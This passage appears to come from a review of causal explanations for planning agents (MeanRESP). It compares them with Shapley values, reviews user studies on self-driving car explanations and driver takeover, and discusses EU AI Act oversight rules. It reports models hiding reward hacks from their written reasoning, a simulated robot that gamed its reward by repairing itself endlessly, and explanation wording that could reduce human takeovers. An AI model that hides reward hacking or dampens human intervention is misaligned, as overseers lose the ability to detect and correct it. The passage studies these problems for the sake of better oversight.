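The researchers measured run time on the Lunar Lander problem with 2 to 8 state factors and 2 to 20 values per factor. The exact version slowed down steeply as either number grew, while the sampled version slowed down much less. They tested only single factors as candidates, which favours the exact version, so the gap should be wider when MeanRESP also scores sets of factors.

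To time the sampled version, Nashed and colleagues drew 10,000 samples for each problem and measured the time until the total error in the scores fell below 0.01 for the last time. This prevented a lucky early estimate from making sampling look faster than it is. They could find that point only by comparing against the exact scores, which a user won't have when a problem is too large for the exact version. How to recognize when an explanation is good enough to stop sampling is a problem they leave open.

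### Comparison with Shapley values

Most methods that score the inputs of a machine-learning model use Shapley values, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised to divide a group's gains among its members. In the braking example, suppose we know nothing about the three factors and consider both values of each equally likely. The chance that the car brakes is then 3/8. As we learn the actual values one at a time, the chance rises to 1. A factor's Shapley value is the average change when we learn its value, taken over every order in which we could learn them. "Moving" gets about 0.458, and the obstacle and the red light get about 0.083 each. These add up to the full rise of 0.625.

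Responsibility scores have no such fixed total, but they have two advantages. A factor with a positive score is always a weak cause, and the method can also score sets of factors, whereas the usual Shapley methods score only single factors.

Nashed and colleagues compared the methods in 60 states from each of four environments. Besides Lunar Lander, they used a highway-driving simulator, a taxi that collects and delivers passengers, and the card game blackjack. The table gives the average correlation between the scores, where 1 is perfect agreement. "Original" and "updated" refer to MeanRESP with the original and updated definitions of a cause.

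| Environment | Original and updated | Original and Shapley | Updated and Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Lunar Lander | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| Taxi | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Blackjack | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.68 |

In Lunar Lander and Taxi, the original formal definition of a cause agrees better with Shapley values than with the updated definition. The choice of definition can therefore matter as much as the choice between causal and Shapley-based scoring.

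A passenger will hear only a few of the reasons, so the researchers also compared the top factors from each method: seven for Highway, four for Lunar Lander, two for Taxi and one for blackjack. The selections differed by about 10–20% on average. The difference was largest in Highway, where the MeanRESP and Shapley selections differed by little more than one of the seven factors.

Some of this disagreement may be sampling error. The researchers took MeanRESP's scores after 1,000 samples, although they had found the results settled only after about 2,000. The comparison also cannot show which method is right, and Nashed and colleagues don't claim it does.

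### Does the Shapley value set a ceiling?

Nashed and colleagues state that the Shapley value of a single factor is always at least as large as its responsibility score. Let φ be 1 if the agent takes its original action and 0 if it doesn't. Let x⁺ be the state after we change the witness variables, x⁻ the state after we change the candidate factor as well, and β the witness size. Their formula for responsibility is the average of

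φ(x⁺) / (1 + β) × (φ(x⁺) − φ(x⁻)),

and the Shapley value is the average of the difference in brackets alone. The fraction in front lies between 0 and 1, so they conclude that responsibility cannot be the larger of the two. This would be correct if the difference were never negative. But when it is negative, multiplying it by such a fraction makes the result larger.

Take an agent with two yes-or-no factors that acts only when they match, and suppose both are "yes". To score the first factor, we switch it to "no":

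- With no witness, the switch stops the action, so both formulas give 1.
- With the second factor as the witness, half the draws leave it at "yes". The switch again stops the action, which gives 1/2 for responsibility and 1 for Shapley.
- The other half set the second factor to "no", which stops the action before we touch the first factor. The switch now restores it, which gives 0 for responsibility and −1 for Shapley.

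With the witness, the averages are 0.25 for responsibility and 0 for the Shapley value. Averaging over the two witness sizes gives a responsibility of 0.625 and a Shapley value of 0.5, so the claim is false. The standard Shapley value also includes draws that leave the first factor unchanged. Including them halves both numbers, so responsibility is still larger.

The claim also requires that changing the factor never restores an action that the witness changes have stopped. Responsibility scores can't be negative, but Bertossi and colleagues had already pointed out that Shapley scores can be, and they found negative scores in their own experiments.

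The claim also requires the score to be an average over every witness size, as in the formula. The pseudocode stops at the smallest size, which makes the claim false even for the braking car, where "moving" has a responsibility of 0.5 and a Shapley value of 0.458. MeanRESP doesn't rely on the claim, but a low Shapley value doesn't justify ruling out a cause.

### Neural networks

The Lunar Lander and Highway policies in these experiments were neural networks that learned by trial and error. MeanRESP can give state explanations for such policies, but not reward or transition explanations, because the networks have no readable model of the world. Nashed and colleagues say one could technically run the same calculations on a network's internal numbers, but the results would be unlikely to mean anything to a user.

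Even for state explanations, the test can rely on states that never occur, as in the robot example. One such state is a lander high above the ground with its legs touching the ground. A network will return an action for that state, but nothing in its training makes the action likely to be good.

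## Choosing what to tell people and testing whether it helps them oversee the agent

MeanRESP can produce a ranked list of causes for several types of explanation, but a passenger may want only one sentence. The scores can't be used to choose a type, because state factors and rewards are scored using different causal models with different ranges of alternatives. Nashed and colleagues therefore asked people, in two online studies with English speakers from the United States and Canada. Participants watched short clips of a simulated highway in which a car changed speed and lane according to a policy from a solved MDP. Every explanation stated that the car did something "because" of one or more reasons.

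### Seven explanations of the same manoeuvre

In the first study, 189 people watched three clips. After each one, they ranked seven explanations by how well they felt each would help someone understand the car's behaviour. Nashed's framework supplied four, one of each type. The other three came from older heuristic methods, which use rules of thumb instead of a formal test for causes:

- For state explanations, Elizalde and colleagues (2009) change each state factor and pick the ones that most affect the value of the state.
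- For reward explanations, Khan and colleagues (2009) look at how often the agent can expect to visit states with extreme rewards.
- For transition explanations, Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016) report how likely different events are.

The participants' order of preference was as follows, with ties where the researchers found no significant difference:

1. Causal state and future-state explanations (tied)
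2. Heuristic state explanations
3. Causal reward and transition explanations (tied)
4. Heuristic reward explanations
5. Heuristic transition explanations

In all three comparisons between explanations that gave the same type of reason, people preferred the causal explanation to the heuristic one. The type of reason also mattered, since people preferred the heuristic state explanation to the causal reward and transition explanations. The future-state explanation, one of the two that people preferred most, is called causal but isn't.

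Nashed and colleagues think the causal explanations did well because they were relevant in every clip. In their example, the car moves from the left lane to the right. The heuristic state explanation was that it did so "because the car was in the left lane", which is true but leaves out what was wrong with that lane. The causal explanation gave the same reason and added that a collision in the left lane was an estimated 2 seconds away and that the right lane was empty.

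The causal sentence is clearly better, but it gives three reasons and the heuristic sentence gives only one. Participants may have liked it because it gave more reasons, regardless of the method that produced it. The researchers could have separated the two effects by having every method give the same number of reasons.

The statistical results are also less reliable than they appear. The researchers compared each of the 21 pairs of methods with a Mann-Whitney test, which assumes that the two sets of scores are independent. But the same 189 people ranked both methods in every pair, and each did so three times. Someone who dislikes numbers in explanations will probably rank those explanations low after every clip, yet the test treats the three rankings as independent. Ranking one explanation first also pushes all the others down. The order of the methods would probably hold under a more suitable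 test, because the reported p-values are below 0.0001, against a threshold of 0.0024. However, a better test would not make up for having only three clips.

Nashed and colleagues also compared the four types of explanation regardless of method. State explanations ranked first, future-state explanations second, and reward and transition explanations tied for last. The comparison used each person's highest-ranked explanation of each type, which put future-state explanations at a disadvantage because they had only one entry while the other types had two each. If people ranked all seven entries at random, the better of two would have an average rank of about 2.7, and a single entry would average 4. This scoring may explain why state explanations ranked above future-state explanations, since the causal versions of the two had tied.

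### Passengers and drivers

Nashed, Goldman, Mahmud and Zilberstein suggested in the 2022 preprint that drivers and passengers may need different explanations. To test this in the second study, the researchers randomly assigned 199 people to be either drivers or passengers. They told passengers that they could not influence the car. They told drivers that the car was driving itself, but that they could press a key at any time to signal that they wanted to take over.

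The study used 12 scene-explanation pairs, all from Nashed's framework, and each participant saw eight. After each clip, participants rated on a five-point scale how the explanation affected their trust in and understanding of the car, and how necessary the explanation was. The most common answer was "somewhat agree".

Only future-state explanations drew significantly different ratings from the two groups (p = 0.0053, against a threshold of 0.0125). The p-value for reward explanations was 0.06, which the researchers rightly treat as inconclusive. They hypothesize that future-state explanations may make the car seem more like an agent by conveying what it intends. The test pooled the ratings for trust, understanding and necessity, and it detects any difference between two distributions, so a designer can't use the result to decide whether drivers or passengers should get more future-state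 explanations. As in the first study, the test treated repeated answers from one person as independent.

Ratings of trust and understanding had a correlation of 0.68 overall, 0.70 among drivers and 0.66 among passengers. Part of this may come from the survey format, because people who tend to agree with survey statements will agree with both. A high correlation is not necessarily good for oversight, because a person who comes to understand that a car has a bad reason for what it does should trust it less. Transition explanations came closest to dividing people in this way. Among drivers, about as many strongly disagreed as strongly agreed that these explanations improved their trust and understanding, and almost none were neutral.

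In both studies, preferences did not vary with age, gender, use of technology or how often people drove. Nashed and colleagues say this should give practitioners confidence that the results will hold in many settings. That seems optimistic, given that both samples came from one online platform and only two countries.

They are more cautious about other limits. Self-reported trust is known to be weak evidence, and participants may have meant different things by the word. The simulation was not very realistic, and the researchers could not afford to bring a similar number of people into a proper driving simulator. Trust also develops over repeated use, which a single session can't capture. Gyevnar and colleagues compared their system, CEMA, with a stronger baseline, explanations written by people. Participants rated CEMA's explanations at least as highly on average, and the explanations increased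 trust in self-driving cars. But this study also measured what people thought of the explanations, and it leaves open whether they would notice a mistake.

### When drivers would take control

The most important result for oversight is in an appendix. For each scene, Nashed and colleagues asked the drivers whether they would take control after seeing each type of explanation. In every scene, drivers were least likely to say yes after state explanations. They were generally most likely to say yes after reward explanations. The rates for transition and future-state explanations varied from scene to scene. The researchers report no significance test for these differences.

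Within each scene, the car and its behaviour were the same and only the stated reason differed, so the choice of explanation alone may affect how readily a person steps in. A manufacturer that wanted fewer takeovers could try to get them by changing the sentence on the screen. It might also reduce takeovers unintentionally if it chose explanations by popularity, because state explanations, the type that makes drivers least likely to intervene, were among the most popular in the first study.

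Drivers may have good reason to feel reassured by a state explanation, because they can often check its facts, such as an empty lane, through the windscreen. But a true and relevant fact can also make a poor decision sound sensible. Reward explanations describe what the car is trying to gain or avoid. Drivers may have wanted control because they disagreed with those aims, or only because the sentences sounded odd.

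The study can't distinguish between these possibilities because it didn't measure whether drivers were right to take over. Suppose drivers see 100 scenes and the car makes a mistake in 10 of them. The invented figures below compare two explanations that reduce takeovers by the same amount.

| | Takeovers when the car is wrong (10 scenes) | Takeovers when the car is right (90 scenes) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
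| No explanation | 8 | 30 | 38 |
| Explanation A | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| Explanation B | 2 | 16 | 18 |

Explanation A removes only needless takeovers. Explanation B also removes six of the eight necessary ones, which could be fatal on a real road. The appendix gives only the equivalent of the last column. The drivers' answers were also hypothetical, and someone who says in a survey that they would take over may not do so at highway speed.

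### Catching an automated system's errors

Researchers can fill in the missing columns by making the system fail on purpose. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, did this with 48 drivers in a motion simulator. Each driver faced six "silent failures", in which the car missed a hazard, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car, and gave no warning. One group had no display. A second saw coloured boxes around the objects the car had detected, a third saw the car's planned path, and a fourth saw both. During a failure, the box around the hazard was missing, the planned path ran through the hazard, or both.

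The boxes improved drivers' awareness of the situation by 0.61 points compared with no display, where the average score was 5.2 and the highest 7. The planned path mainly raised trust. Drivers who saw both displays reported the largest gain in trust, about 21 points where the average was 46, but they were less aware of the situation than drivers who saw only the boxes.

Drivers who were more aware of the situation were more likely to take over successfully. The type of display had no significant direct effect on success, although the study was too small to rule out a moderate one. Wang and colleagues conclude that displays help mainly by improving awareness. Their models of awareness and trust account for repeated answers from the same driver, which Nashed's tests do not.

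*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found a similar difference between information that people can check and a verdict that they can only accept or reject. Human raters fact-checked claims about which an AI assistant was unsure. Showing them the assistant's verdict helped when it was right and hurt when it was wrong, so they gained nothing overall. Showing them only the evidence and search results raised their accuracy from 61.5% to 79.3% when the assistant was right and did not lower it when the assistant was wrong.

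A car can't withhold its decision in this way, because the passenger sees what it does. The closest equivalent is a state explanation that cites visible facts. If the car says the right lane is empty and the driver can see a motorcycle in it, the driver has found the fault. A state explanation is much less likely to expose a wrong probability or a badly chosen reward, because it doesn't mention either. This suggests matching the explanation to the likely fault: state explanations for perception errors, transition explanations for wrong probabilities, and reward explanations for badly chosen rewards. A driver with two seconds to react could not read all three, and neither of Nashed's studies tested matching them to faults.

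MeanRESP finds causes by changing an explicit planner's inputs and rerunning the calculation, whereas a language model's written reasoning is itself an output of the model and can omit what the model did. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the share of a model's reward hacks (shortcuts to a high score) that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4% over a small training run that put direct pressure on its written reasoning.

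### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14*, a consolidated text of the relevant rule as of July 2026, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

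- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output; and
- intervene, or stop the system safely.

The article mentions interpretation tools but does not require any particular kind of explanation, causal or otherwise. MeanRESP could help with monitoring and interpretation, but the takeover result leaves open whether it would reduce automation bias or add to it. A provider could not settle this by showing that users like the explanations or feel that they understand the system.

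The legal paper *Automation bias in the AI Act* finds the Act's duty on awareness of automation bias hard to enforce. It also argues that the Act, by focusing on providers, does too little about how design and context cause the bias. The drivers' answers illustrate the point about design. If the wording of a reason can change how often people want to take over, warning them about automation bias may not be enough.

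The EU postponed these rules in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI built into regulated products. Self-driving cars come mainly under separate EU vehicle law, whose future rules on AI will have to take the Act's requirements into account.

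### Trust and reliance

Nashed and colleagues asked participants about trust, but they conclude that people's reliance on machines is probably the better thing to study. One practical reason is that reliance is behaviour, which researchers can sometimes observe directly, for example by counting takeovers, whereas trust is a belief, and people define it differently.

Their other reason is philosophical. People can feel betrayed by someone they trusted, but only disappointed by a clock they relied on. On this view, trust makes sense only when the other party has aims of its own and might put them first. Robots have objectives, but people build them to be useful, so those objectives match ours "to the extent that we can model and program accurately". The researchers conclude that whether a robot succeeds depends purely on its competence. They set aside cases where users want different things,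 and add that people may still trust a robot's designers, who can be careless or malicious.

The argument works for a car that brakes late because it plans badly, but less well for the researchers' simulated robot, which repaired itself endlessly because each repair earned 2 points. That robot was competent. It found the policy with the highest reward, and a better planner would have found the same loophole. The fault was in the goal its designer gave it. The researchers' qualification about accurate programming covers this case, but their conclusion that failure depends on the robot's competence does not. They would probably call this a failure of the designer's competence, but the person overseeing the robot still has to deal with a machine that is good at pursuing the wrong goal.

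To judge whether to rely on the robot, people need to know what it is trying to achieve as well as how well it does so. A long record of carrying out its plans without breaking down doesn't show this, because the repairing robot could build up such a record at the repair point without ever reaching a goal. Reward explanations are the most direct way to tell people what the robot is trying to achieve, but participants ranked them near the bottom. Even a reward explanation might not have been enough here, because the one for the robot's move towards the repair point left out the reward for repairs.
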